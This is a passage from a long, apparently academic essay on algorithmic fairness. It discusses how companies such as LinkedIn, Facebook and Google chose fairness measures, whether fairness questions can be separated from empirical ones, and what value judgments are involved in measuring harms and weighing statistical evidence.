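The invented counts for harassing posts show how large the effect can be. Suppose the 200 harassing posts in group A and the 125 in group B were qualified candidates instead, and the system showed recruiters only candidates with high scores. A given score would mean the same thing in both groups, but recruiters would never see 20% of the qualified people in group A and 36% in group B, where qualified people are rarer.

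LinkedIn's wording makes the choice easy to miss. Jain and colleagues explain predictive parity as giving "equally qualified" candidates similar scores. Predictive parity fits that description if "equally qualified" means having the same chance of success given the evidence. But if it means that both candidates would in fact succeed, a requirement on error rates fits instead, and the overlooked people in group B have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes the same point about the principle of treating like cases alike, which both sides of the COMPAS dispute could invoke. An engineer told only to treat equally qualified people equally would not know which measure to calculate.

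Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, finds unstated value judgments of this kind in academic work on fairness. One example is a proposal to reduce errors for a disadvantaged group by collecting more data about its members. The mathematics is sound, but the proposal assumes that collecting data is harmless, even though such groups often already face more surveillance. More training data is also among the first remedies LinkedIn's engineers should try, so even steps that avoid demographic data can raise normative questions.

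Jain and colleagues concede much of the objection. They write that predictive parity may only preserve the status quo and could unintentionally harm underrepresented groups. If members of some group have rarely used the site, the model may give all of them low scores, including the highly qualified ones. They call accepting this a "conscious choice" and argue that it keeps the algorithm from adding to existing bias while product teams work on outcomes. For instance, a product could maintain predictive parity in 95% of sessions and use the other 5% to show people who might be qualified but about whom the model has too little data. Data on the ones who do well is then used to train the model, which learns to recommend people like them.

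On this reply, different people can still handle the fairness questions and the empirical ones. The engineers' work rests on a value judgment, as the objection holds, but the company's leaders can make that judgment. The questions also still differ in meaning, because "How large is the gap?" is not the same question as "Is this the gap that matters?" But their answers are only partly independent. An engineer can measure a gap in predictive parity without any opinion about the default, but cannot conclude from the result that the model is unbiased without relying on somebody's answer to the normative question.

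The reply gives less support to separating the questions in time. Jain and colleagues say that choosing a fairness definition for a product requires a deep understanding of that product, yet their default covers every product that allocates scarce opportunities. A default allows exceptions, but somebody has to notice when a product needs one. Engineers are best placed to notice that a system overlooks 36% of one group's qualified members, but this framework doesn't require them to calculate that figure. Asking them to report error rates alongside predictive parity to the product's owner would help, without requiring them to decide which matters more.

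### Re-ranking candidates by gender

LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for hiring, is a test case for whether fairness questions can be separated from empirical ones. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes software that reorders search results so that the gender mix at the top matches the mix among everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria.

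The software works out each gender's share, p, of the people who meet the criteria, then fills the list from the top. Among the first k candidates, each gender should have at least p × k places, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. When a gender is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender is still below its maximum. If 40% of the people who meet the criteria are women, the top ten will contain four women and six men.

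In 2018, LinkedIn tested reordered search results for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the new order. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered favorably did not change measurably. LinkedIn then gave the reordered results to all recruiters.

Geyik and colleagues presented this method as algorithmic fairness and linked it to a recognized technical criterion, equal opportunity. If everyone who meets the search criteria counts as qualified, a ranking that matches the pool's gender mix gives qualified women and men the same chance of appearing near the top. Four years later, Jain and colleagues classified the same method as product equity. They regard such interventions as product decisions that happen to use AI, not as changes to make the AI itself fair.

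The re-ranking and the correction to "People Also Viewed" are technically similar. Both use gender, act after a model has produced its scores, and can move women up a list. But the purpose of the correction is to make scores more accurate, while the purpose of the re-ranking is to make a list representative. The line between the two halves therefore depends on the purpose of a change, not on the component that carries it out.

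A company can still separate the fairness decision from the technical work when it assigns tasks. A product owner can decide that recruiters should see representative lists, and engineers can write the software. Assigning the work by component might have left the whole decision to engineers, but Geyik and colleagues found that product, legal and public relations staff also had to agree.

However, people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about which purpose a change serves. In the example of the 80 men and 20 women, re-ranking would put four women on each page of 20 candidates without adding any women to the list. Someone who defines equal treatment by error rates could say that this only gives qualified women the same chance of appearing early as qualified men, while someone who defines equal treatment by predictive parity would say that the change goes further than that, because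 a woman may now appear above a man with a higher score. LinkedIn therefore needs a definition of fairness before it can tell which half of its framework a change belongs to, so it cannot use the framework to settle who should choose the definition.

### Should error rates be equal?

LinkedIn and Facebook both favor fairness measures based on what a score means, and must answer people who want equal error rates. In the chemotherapy example from Bakalar and colleagues, the 20% threshold leaves two of the nine cancers in women (22%) and three of the seven in men (43%) untreated.

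One way to bring the rates together would be to stop treating the women with a 25% risk. The women's rate would rise to 44%, almost exactly the men's, but two more women with cancer would go untreated and no man would be better off. Treating the men with a one-in-six risk as well would catch two more cancers but give ten other men unnecessary chemotherapy. Because the doctor counts an untreated cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary course of chemotherapy, the men as a group would be worse off, and their rate would fall to 14%, well below the women's. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that anyone who insists on equal rates must value equality in a particular ratio more than reducing harm to people.

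Equal error rates are open to further objections when the system removes harassing posts. They usually require a more lenient threshold for the group that posts more harassment, which implies that harassment from that group matters less. Error rates also depend on how many easy cases there are. If a system wrongly removes 20 of a group's 1,000 harmless posts, its false positive rate is 2%. If the group then posts 1,000 birthday greetings and the system leaves them all up, the rate falls to 1%, although the system treats nobody better than before.

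People could also exploit a rule that groups must have equal false negative rates. Suppose the system misses 30 of a group's 100 harassing posts. Some members then post 100 blatant insults, and the system catches them all. The group's false negative rate drops from 30% to 15%. To get back to 30%, the system would have to let another 30 harassing posts through.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) grants that unequal error rates can look like a sign of injustice, as when courts wrongly convict Black defendants more often than white ones, but says there are many counterexamples. In one by the philosopher Hedden, who wrote *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, each person in two rooms holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts each toss from the marking. If the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the program's error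 rates can differ between them, even though it uses the best evidence available and ignores which room anyone is in.

These arguments show that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but not that error rates never matter. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfairness. In the cancer example, the ratio is 11 to 2 for women and 6 to 3 for men. An investigator would be right to ask why, and would find that the hospital applies the same threshold to both groups but that their risks are distributed differently.

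### What critics of the cost argument can challenge

Facebook's case against equal error rates depends on assumptions that no measurement can confirm. One is that harms to different people add up to a total that a system should minimize. This is easy to accept in the hospital, because each patient would choose the same policy for themselves. But the two kinds of error mostly hurt different people in harassment cases, as they do with spam. Someone who denies that enough small annoyances to posters can outweigh serious abuse of one person would reject the total even if they accepted every estimate in it.

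A second assumption is that the distribution of burdens doesn't matter in itself. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) split the choice of a fairness measure into six value-laden questions. One is what pattern a just distribution should have, such as equality or the best possible result for the worst-off group. Another is which features give people a claim to equal consideration.

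In the cancer example, people looking at the same 66 patients can disagree about fairness because they disagree about which patients to compare. Averaged over all patients, with or without cancer, the harm from errors is about 0.56 per woman and 0.56 per man, so someone who thinks all patients have an equal claim will see almost perfect equality. Someone who thinks the comparison should be among people who have cancer will see men faring about twice as badly.

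A hospital that gave priority to the worse-off group would still use the 20% threshold, because that threshold minimizes the total harm to each group. Only someone who values equality for its own sake, enough to accept harm to one group without helping the other, has a reason to change it. If the groups had to compete, for example because the hospital had too few treatment places, priority for the worse-off could lead to a different policy.

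The third assumption is that past injustice matters only if it changes how much harm an error does. Bakalar and colleagues can give a group a different cost ratio if a wrongful decision harms its members more. Several philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think this is too narrow. Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay a loan has trouble showing it. Hellman argues that a decision-maker has a moral reason not to carry an earlier injustice forward, even when the data are accurate. Lazar and Stone object to models that work less well for disadvantaged groups when a company could improve them at reasonable cost.

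These complaints concern how people came to look risky, or how little information the model provides about them, and a cost ratio reflects neither directly. Facebook's engineers would investigate a shortage of data or useful features, which would partly satisfy Lazar and Stone. That investigation does not help a person whom an accurate model scores badly because of what happened to their parents, and equal error rates might not either. Bakalar and colleagues cite research by Liu and colleagues in which equalizing false negative rates would predictably lower some African American borrowers' credit scores in certain lending situations.

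Counterexamples about coins do little to answer this third kind of criticism. Hertweck and colleagues point out that the groups in these examples are designed to be causally irrelevant, whereas race and gender may affect both people's outcomes and the predictions about them. Empirical research can partly settle whether a group's history explains a difference in error rates, but not how much weight that history deserves.

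Other teams have reached the opposite conclusion from Facebook's. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a model that predicts whether returning a child to their family will succeed. Its developers saw compelling arguments for four definitions of fairness and chose equal error rates because these best matched what they and their stakeholders valued. The technical team took part in this normative choice, but did so openly and gave its reasons.

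### Google's conditional equality

Google's choice is especially informative because its system resembles Facebook's. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, by Beutel, Chen and colleagues, describes a model that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. Google acts against items that score above a threshold. Beutel and colleagues considered calibration, which is close to LinkedIn's measure, but decided it did not reflect users' experience. They compared false positive rates instead, because a false positive means Google acts against someone who followed the rules.

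Their original model wrongly acted against one group's items at 5.3 times the rate for everyone else. The items differed, however. Several human raters had scored each one, and more of the group's acceptable items were close to the policy's limit. Beutel and colleagues thought it understandable for a model to make mistakes where people were uncertain. They therefore proposed conditional equality, which requires equal false positive rates among items that are alike in some chosen respect:

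P(ŷ ≥ τ | s = 1, y < τ, A = a) = P(ŷ ≥ τ | s = 0, y < τ, A = a)

Here ŷ is the model's score, τ is the threshold, s shows whether the user belongs to the group, and y is the raters' average score. An item was acceptable if y < τ. A is the feature on which items must be alike (in the LinkedIn formula, A stood for the group). The equation must hold for every value a of A.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose a model wrongly acts against 1% of clearly acceptable items and 10% of acceptable but doubtful ones, whoever posted them. If half of one group's acceptable items are doubtful, its false positive rate is 5.5%. If only a tenth of everyone else's acceptable items are doubtful, their rate is 1.9%. The ordinary false positive rates differ almost threefold, but conditional equality holds exactly. In Google's data, comparing items with similar ratings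 appears to have reduced the measured disparity from 5.3 to 2.62 before anyone changed the model.

The measure avoids Facebook's problem with birthday greetings, because easy items no longer dilute the errors on hard ones. But someone has to choose which feature items must share to be compared. Google could have compared items that people made for the same purpose. Beutel and colleagues rejected this partly because error rates could then be higher for some purposes than others, and the system would pass the test even if one group preferred those purposes and so suffered more errors. They hoped that having to name the feature would make engineers think about its implications.

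If raters find a group's posts doubtful because they misunderstand its dialect, a fairness measure that conditions on their ratings will miss the resulting errors. Some annotators of tweets in African American English seem to have misunderstood the dialect in this way. Beutel and colleagues assumed that their raters were unbiased and said that this assumption needed more research.

Beutel and colleagues then improved the model. A small neural network lowered the ratio for the first group from 2.62 to 1.44, and adding a training penalty for scores that correlated with group membership lowered it to 1.05. For a second group, the penalty reduced the ratio to 1.11 but did not lower the group's own false positive rate. Bakalar and colleagues warn about this kind of result. Beutel and colleagues also considered it a shortcoming and wanted later work to improve accuracy for the group as well as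 narrow the gap.

Facebook and Google were both judging software that acts against rule-breaking content, and both had capable engineers who knew the mathematics. They still chose different measures, because they disagreed about whether to give more weight to how serious each error is or to how often it happens to people who have done nothing wrong. But Google needed engineering knowledge to state its options. No one could ask whether a doubtful rating should excuse a higher error rate until people had rated the items and compared the groups. A product owner could have answered that question, but the engineers would have had to raise it.

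## Whether unfairness can be measured without a value judgment

Facebook, LinkedIn and Google chose different fairness measures, but all the measures compare what a system predicted with what was true. Sometimes the truth is easy to record. A website can log perfectly whether a user clicked a button, as Bakalar and colleagues point out. But people have to judge whether a post was harassment, whether an applicant deserved a job or how badly a patient needed care, and they often disagree because they have different values.

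This is the basis of an argument that nobody can measure unfairness in such cases without relying on a value judgment:

1. An error is a departure from the right answer.
2. For harassment, merit or need, the right answer depends on a standard that people dispute, partly on moral grounds.
3. So the number of errors a system makes depends on that standard.
4. Any comparison of groups' error rates therefore depends on it too.

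The argument is against separation in knowledge. If it is correct, nobody can tell whether a model errs more often on one group's posts without first deciding, at least provisionally, what counts as harassment. The argument applies more strongly to harassment than to clicks, because a value judgment can affect every harassment label. Recording clicks takes no moral judgment, although somebody has to decide that clicks are the outcome to check.

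### Concepts that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something, as "courage" and "cruelty" do. "Good" and "right" are called thin because they evaluate a thing without describing it much. *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's definition, under which a concept is thick if facts guide how people apply it, applying it supports conclusions about what ought to be done, and people's interests and values determine which things belong under it.

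Harassment meets all three. The number of messages someone sent is a fact, and calling those messages harassment gives a platform a reason to act. A threat, a sexual insult and a fortieth unwanted message have little in common as text, but they belong together because of how they wrong the recipient.

Hilary Putnam thought that thick concepts expose the limits of the distinction between facts and values, while other philosophers think these concepts are compatible with many views of ethics. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova leaves that dispute open and asks what scientists should do with findings that contain such concepts. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment.

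One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test it, researchers must decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. The decision can change the result. In 2010, Kahneman and Deaton found that high income improved people's evaluations of their lives but not their emotional well-being. "The model misses more of the harassment aimed at women" is also a mixed claim, and a different definition of harassment might reverse it.

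One response is to put the definition into the claim. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished endorsing a standard from estimating how far something meets it. Following Nagel, an analyst could say, "If harassment is whatever the written policy covers, the model misses more of the harassment aimed at women." Someone who thinks the policy is much too narrow can accept that sentence. Facebook's practice of checking labelers against an expert in the written policy produces conditional claims like this one.

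Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". Asking the community doesn't settle which one to use, because its members disagree, and there are too many definitions to test them all. Researchers could leave the choice to philosophers or democratic bodies, but value questions keep coming up during the research, even in small decisions about procedure. Researchers also learn about values from the facts they study. For example, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans.

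Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers that dividing the labor need not waste this knowledge, because whoever chooses the definition can and should consult the researchers. Researchers could also report, without endorsing any definition, how many people in a community accept each one. Peters is right that one group can choose the definition and another can do the measuring, but if value questions keep coming up, the two groups will have to talk often. A platform's policy staff cannot meet about every doubtful post, so labelers will settle some of these questions themselves.

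Risjord and colleagues accept that thick concepts cannot be split into a factual part and an evaluative part, but deny that values must therefore influence the testing of mixed claims. Their case is "hypersegregation", a term that the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in the 1980s. Massey and Denton distinguished five patterns of residential segregation and chose an index for each. For how unevenly two groups are spread over a city, they used

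D = ½ Σ |xᵢ/X − yᵢ/Y|

Here xᵢ/X is the share of the city's minority residents who live in neighborhood i, and yᵢ/Y is the share of its white residents who live there. Suppose 80% of a city's Black residents and 10% of its white residents live in one neighborhood, and the rest live in a second. Then D = ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, so 70% of the Black residents would have to move to make the distribution even. A group is hypersegregated if it scores at least 0.6 on four of the five indices.

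Values helped to shape this definition. Massey and Denton counted living near the city center as a form of segregation partly because the worst housing was there. But Wilkes and Iceland needed only arithmetic to apply the indices to the 2000 census. They found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. Risjord and colleagues argue that values should stay out of this stage because they would either leave the result unchanged or distort it.

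This answers the worry that each side in a political dispute will have its own error rates and no way to compare them. Once a definition is fixed, people with opposed values should get the same number. However, the census only has to count residents, whereas a harassment reviewer has to apply a rule that may contain thick words such as "degrading". The community members who annotated reclaimed slurs for Chance and colleagues agreed only slightly more often than they would have by labeling at random. Impartial testing requires a definition that people with different values apply in the same way. Whether a policy meets that condition is an empirical question, which a company could investigate by having people who disagree about the policy label the same posts.

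Even a clear definition rules out some findings in advance. As Alexandrova points out, a life-satisfaction questionnaire cannot identify someone who complains constantly but is doing well. Similarly, an audit that counts only slurs cannot show that one group receives more harassment in polite language.

### From a concept to a measurement

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply to automated systems the methods that social scientists have long used to measure things they cannot observe. They call something like socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness a construct. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income or pupils' test scores, and the procedure for doing so is its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

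Some mismatches don't involve disputed values. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received during a one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then get less in benefits. Nobody thinks that monthly income depends on which day the employer pays. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start of the period and checking whether the result changed.

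Other mismatches are harder to detect. COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other tools that rely on arrests would give false reassurance, because they would have the same flaw.

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to and is useful. Most concern accuracy, but "consequential validity" concerns the effects of using the measurement, and assessing it includes asking "What world do we wish to live in?" On this account, fully validating a measurement requires a value judgment.

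A defender of the split could reply that this aspect concerns how a measurement is used, not whether it is accurate. One of Jacobs and Wallach's own examples supports the reply. If a designer sets the height of a kitchen counter by the standing height of someone who uses a wheelchair, that person may find the counter useless. The standing height was measured correctly, but the designer needed a different measurement, and choosing which one to use could be a product decision. The reply is less convincing for harassment or merit, where people can disagree about whether the measurement was right.

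### When cost stood in for need

In the United States, health-care providers use software to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health problems. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one model used for this purpose. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the programs are meant for the patients who would benefit most, but the designers of these models substitute need for benefit and then cost for need. They assume that the patients who would benefit most are those with the greatest need for care, and that cost reflects need. The software therefore predicts each patient's future costs from past costs.

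Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach write that one might have expected the opposite pattern, given the large racial disparities in health in the United States. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. Costs reflect access to care as well as illness, and Black patients had tended to incur lower costs than white patients with the same need.

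An ordinary fairness check could miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each unit of need leads to $1,000 of spending on a patient with good access to care and $800 on a patient with poor access. A program that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000 will take patients with good access at 8 units of need, but patients with poor access only at 10, which is 25% more. The model might still predict every patient's costs perfectly. It would then satisfy predictive parity if the check uses cost as the outcome, because patients with the same score have the same costs in both groups, but it would fail if the check uses need, because at the same score patients with poor access are needier.

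Bakalar and colleagues call the remedy in this case "simply better machine learning", because people who cared only about efficiency might have made the same change. They say in a footnote that their treatment of biased labels does not cover the choice of label. Engineers investigating a gap between groups might still discover that they had chosen the wrong label. In the invented example, however, a check based on cost would find no gap, so the engineers would have no reason to investigate.

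The health-care case supports the argument from concepts less than it may seem to. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing costs with patients' health. They did not first have to resolve a moral dispute about need, because hardly anyone would say that a sick person who cannot get to a doctor needs less care.

The designers make value judgments when they choose a replacement for cost. Jacobs and Wallach note that patient benefit can be understood in several ways. A patient whose illness no treatment can improve may have great need but gain little from the program, while a less sick patient might gain a lot. Somebody has to decide which of them should get the place. If the program's purpose were to reduce spending, it would be reasonable to predict future cost, and critics would have to object to the purpose instead of the measurement.

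### Checking human labelers

Facebook's method for checking human labelers shows how a definition can determine whether bias is found. Labelers answer only yes or no, so Bakalar and colleagues infer the labelers' thresholds using signal detection theory, which researchers have also applied to radar operators and medical diagnosis.

The theory supposes that a labeler who reads a post weighs the evidence that it breaks the rule and arrives at a single number, the signal. The labeler flags the post if the signal is above a threshold t. Signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Signals from violating posts follow a curve of the same shape with mean d′, so a larger d′ means that the labeler can tell the two apart more easily. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the error rates are

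FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

FNR = Φ(t − d′)

The analyst knows the error rates, because an expert in the written policy has judged the same posts, and can solve for the other quantities:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

If φ is the share of posts that break the rule, the labelers' cost ratio is

c = (1 − φ)/φ × exp(−t·d′ + d′²/2)

The fraction (1 − φ)/φ gives the odds that a post is harmless before anyone has read it. The exponential term adjusts those odds for what the labeler has learned, by comparing how often harmless and violating posts produce a signal at the threshold. The product is the odds that a post at the threshold is harmless. For a labeler who minimizes total cost, these odds equal the cost ratio.

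Now suppose labelers read 1,000 posts and flag 115. Under a narrow policy, 100 of the posts are violations. A broader policy also forbids sarcastic put-downs, which adds 50 violations. The labelers flagged 20 of those 50.

| | Narrow policy | Broader policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100 | 150 |
| Violating posts flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Violating posts missed | 30 | 60 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 25 |
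| False positive rate | 45 of 900 (5%) | 25 of 850 (2.9%) |
| False negative rate | 30% | 40% |
| Labelers' threshold (t) | 1.64 | 1.89 |
| Separation (d′) | 2.17 | 2.14 |
| Cost ratio (c) | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The labelers made the same decisions in both columns. Under the narrow policy, they seem to treat a missed violation as 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag, and under the broader one, they seem to treat the two errors as equally bad. If the company had decided on a ratio of 1, it would conclude under the narrow policy that the labelers were too quick to flag posts, and under the broader one it would have no reason to intervene. Bakalar and colleagues suggest nudging labelers who are too quick to flag toward a more appropriate threshold, and cite evidence that incentives can change the thresholds people use.

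A comparison between groups can change in the same way. Suppose that group A wrote these 1,000 posts. Group B also wrote 1,000 posts, none of them sarcastic put-downs, and its figures match the narrow column under either policy. Under the narrow policy, the cost ratio is 2.7 for both groups, so the audit shows no unfairness. Under the broader policy, it is 1.0 for group A and 2.7 for group B, so the labelers seem to take harassment less seriously when it comes from group A. The audit's result therefore depends on whether sarcastic put-downs count as harassment.

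The example supports the argument's conclusion, but an analyst could fill in both columns without an opinion about sarcasm. Alexandrova recommends that researchers check whether a finding holds under each disputed definition. If it does, they can report it without settling the dispute. Otherwise, she would let a group choose the definition, including experts, the people who will use the finding and the people it will affect. Britain's Office for National Statistics similarly consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 when deciding how to measure national well-being.

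Facebook's method also has a technical weakness. Bakalar and colleagues warn that it will give incorrect estimates if some posts obviously violate the policy, some are obviously harmless and others are ambiguous, because two bell curves cannot represent three types of post. Disputes about a policy are likely to center on the ambiguous posts, so the method may be least reliable in the cases where the definition makes the most difference.

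### Four levels of measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way of keeping disputes about a concept apart from disputes about how to measure it. They adapt a framework from political science that has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word.
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which links the word to things that people can observe.
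- The measurement instruments are the procedures for applying the definition, such as guidelines for annotators or a classifier.
- The measurements are the results.

Their main example is text in which an AI system demeans social groups. A team might decide to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then list patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. Only then would it recruit annotators and write their instructions.

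If someone with a disability objects that the list should include calling disabled people "inspirational", the dispute is about the concept, whereas if annotators overlook comparisons to animals, the problem is with an instrument. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the two lets people who know nothing about machine learning take part in disputes about the concept. Otherwise, many choices about meaning can be examined only through technical procedures that are hard for outsiders to follow.

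The two columns in the labeling example measure different systematized concepts, so they do not conflict. Wallach and colleagues therefore accept that the numbers depend on a choice about meaning. Their framework lets others see and challenge that choice, much as Facebook's policy level is meant to do.

The separation is harder to maintain when a team tests whether its measurements are valid. Wallach and colleagues use the seven aspects of validity from Jacobs and Wallach, but several of these tests cannot show whether the definition or the instrument is at fault:

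| Aspect of validity | What the team asks | Does a bad result show what is at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the results look reasonable? | Often, because a reviewer can name the problem |
| Content | Does the definition cover the concept, and do the instruments follow the definition? | Yes, because the team can examine each separately |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with established measurements of the same or a similar concept? | Only if both use the same definition |
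| Discriminant | Do the results differ suitably from measurements of other things, such as hostile text? | No |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what people already know about the concept? | Not without further tests |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related things outside the definition? | Not without further tests |
| Consequential | What happens when people make and use the measurements? | It depends, since any stage can cause harm |

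For instance, suppose the team knows that demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, but its measurements don't show this. The definition may leave out what offends users, or the annotators may be missing examples that it covers. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a second instrument that uses the same definition, such as a classifier trained to find the same patterns. If the classifier's results match the complaints, the annotators were probably at fault. If they don't, the definition may be the problem, and the team may have to reconsider what it means by "demeaning", although the classifier could also have learned the annotators' mistakes.

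Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that teams often have to move back and forth between the definition and the instrument, refining the definition because of feasibility and cost. These changes can have moral consequences. If a team drops a pattern because annotators take too long to recognize it, a budget decision has changed which insults count. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it does leave an explicit definition, so others could notice the omission.

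Validation can also make a definition look more secure than it is. Alexandrova complains in a blog post, *Is Well-being a Number?*, that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behavior, which hides the value judgments in the questionnaires. Similarly, a harassment classifier may agree with three others only because all four teams made the same assumption.

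### Unfairness in generative systems

These problems are more common with systems that write text, because evaluators often have no recorded outcome to compare with the text. Wallach and colleagues criticize StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes. Both define stereotypes only in general terms and rely on crowdworkers, who may disagree about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. A model's score then partly reflects those workers' own views.

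Evaluators also have to choose which outputs to examine. A company that wants to know what typical users will see should sample from ordinary use, while one developing safeguards might sample responses to people trying to provoke the system. The same model could look much worse in the second sample.

Writing an explicit definition takes a lot of work. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help. They used OpenAI's o3 model to produce structured definitions of "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy" in two ways. The first used a single prompt. The second used several AI agents to review the literature, simulate a panel of experts with different perspectives, and draft and criticize a definition. For comparison, the researchers put definitions from published papers into the same format.

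One human expert gave all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric 1 out of 5 for clarity. For digital empathy, a different expert gave 4 to the single-prompt version, 2 to the published one and 1 to the one from the agents. Each concept had only one expert, and both experts were co-authors of the study, so the scores are weak evidence about which method is best. The published definition of hate-based rhetoric scored no better than the other two, which suggests that people also have difficulty defining it clearly, although converting that definition from prose may have made it less clear.

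The simulated panel could also give the impression that someone has consulted the people affected. Agarwal and colleagues say that the panel is meant to suggest a wide range of possibilities, not to reproduce any group's views, and that AI should not replace human judgment. A fairness team that adopted the panel's definition without discussing it would have made a value judgment that no person had considered.

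Agarwal and colleagues also devised a way to compare definitions without deciding which is right. Annotators, human or automated, label the same texts under each definition, and an analyst calculates how well one set of labels predicts the other. If one definition distinguishes reclaimed slurs from hostile ones and the other calls both profanity, the distinction cannot be recovered from the second set of labels. A fairness team could use this method to check whether a broad definition loses differences that matter to a particular group. But two definitions could both distinguish reclaimed slurs from hostile ones and disagree about whether the reclaimed ones count as hate. Their labels would predict each other perfectly, even though the definitions would give different error rates.

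## Whether weighing the evidence takes a value judgment

Suppose a company has settled what counts as harassment, and every label is correct. An analyst checking a model for unfairness still sees only a sample of posts, and two groups in a sample nearly always differ a little by chance. The analyst has to decide how strong the evidence of a difference must be before reporting one. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether decisions like this require value judgments.

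They disagree about the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and social values may influence what scientists study and what people do with the results, but not the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, explains that philosophers wanted to hold science above the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s. They distinguished the discovery of ideas from their justification, and held that only reason and evidence should count in justification. If the ideal is attainable, a fairness check could be purely empirical once someone had defined its terms.

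### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual attacks on the ideal were weak. Scientists must choose which problem to study, for example, but defenders of the ideal can answer that this choice comes before the research. Similarly, a company's priorities may lead it to check its harassment model before its advertising model without affecting what the check finds. Rudner's own argument is about the research itself:

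1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner would demand much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

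Anyone who runs a statistical test, for example, must choose a significance level, the chance of announcing a difference when none exists. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook on the customary levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%: "There is nothing sacred about these three values."

### A fairness check with an uncertain result

In an invented example, a model sends posts to human reviewers if it rates them likely enough to be harassing. An analyst estimates the share of harassing posts among those that only just qualify for review (the implied threshold) at 0.24 for group A and 0.20 for group B. Members of group B therefore seem to face review on weaker evidence. The difference is 0.04, with a standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample) of 0.025.

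If the real thresholds were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time, so p is about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval, the range of real differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.009 to 0.089.

| | 5% test | 20% test |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference the analyst would report | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Verdict on a difference of 0.04 | No disparity | Disparity |
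| Chance of a false alarm if the groups' thresholds are equal | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of missing a real difference of 0.04 | 64% | 37% |

Two analysts could agree about every post and every calculation and still reach opposite verdicts. The 5% test limits needless investigations by the engineers, but it would miss a real gap of this size nearly two times out of three. Labeling four times as many posts would halve the standard error and cut the chance of missing the gap to 11%. But experts' time costs money, so somebody has to decide how much a better answer is worth.

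Escalating the finding, by asking engineers to investigate, is a decision with a cost ratio of its own. Let a needless investigation cost 1 and a missed gap cost k. If P is the probability that the gap is real, escalating has an expected cost of 1 − P, and doing nothing has an expected cost of k·P. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

P > 1/(1 + k)

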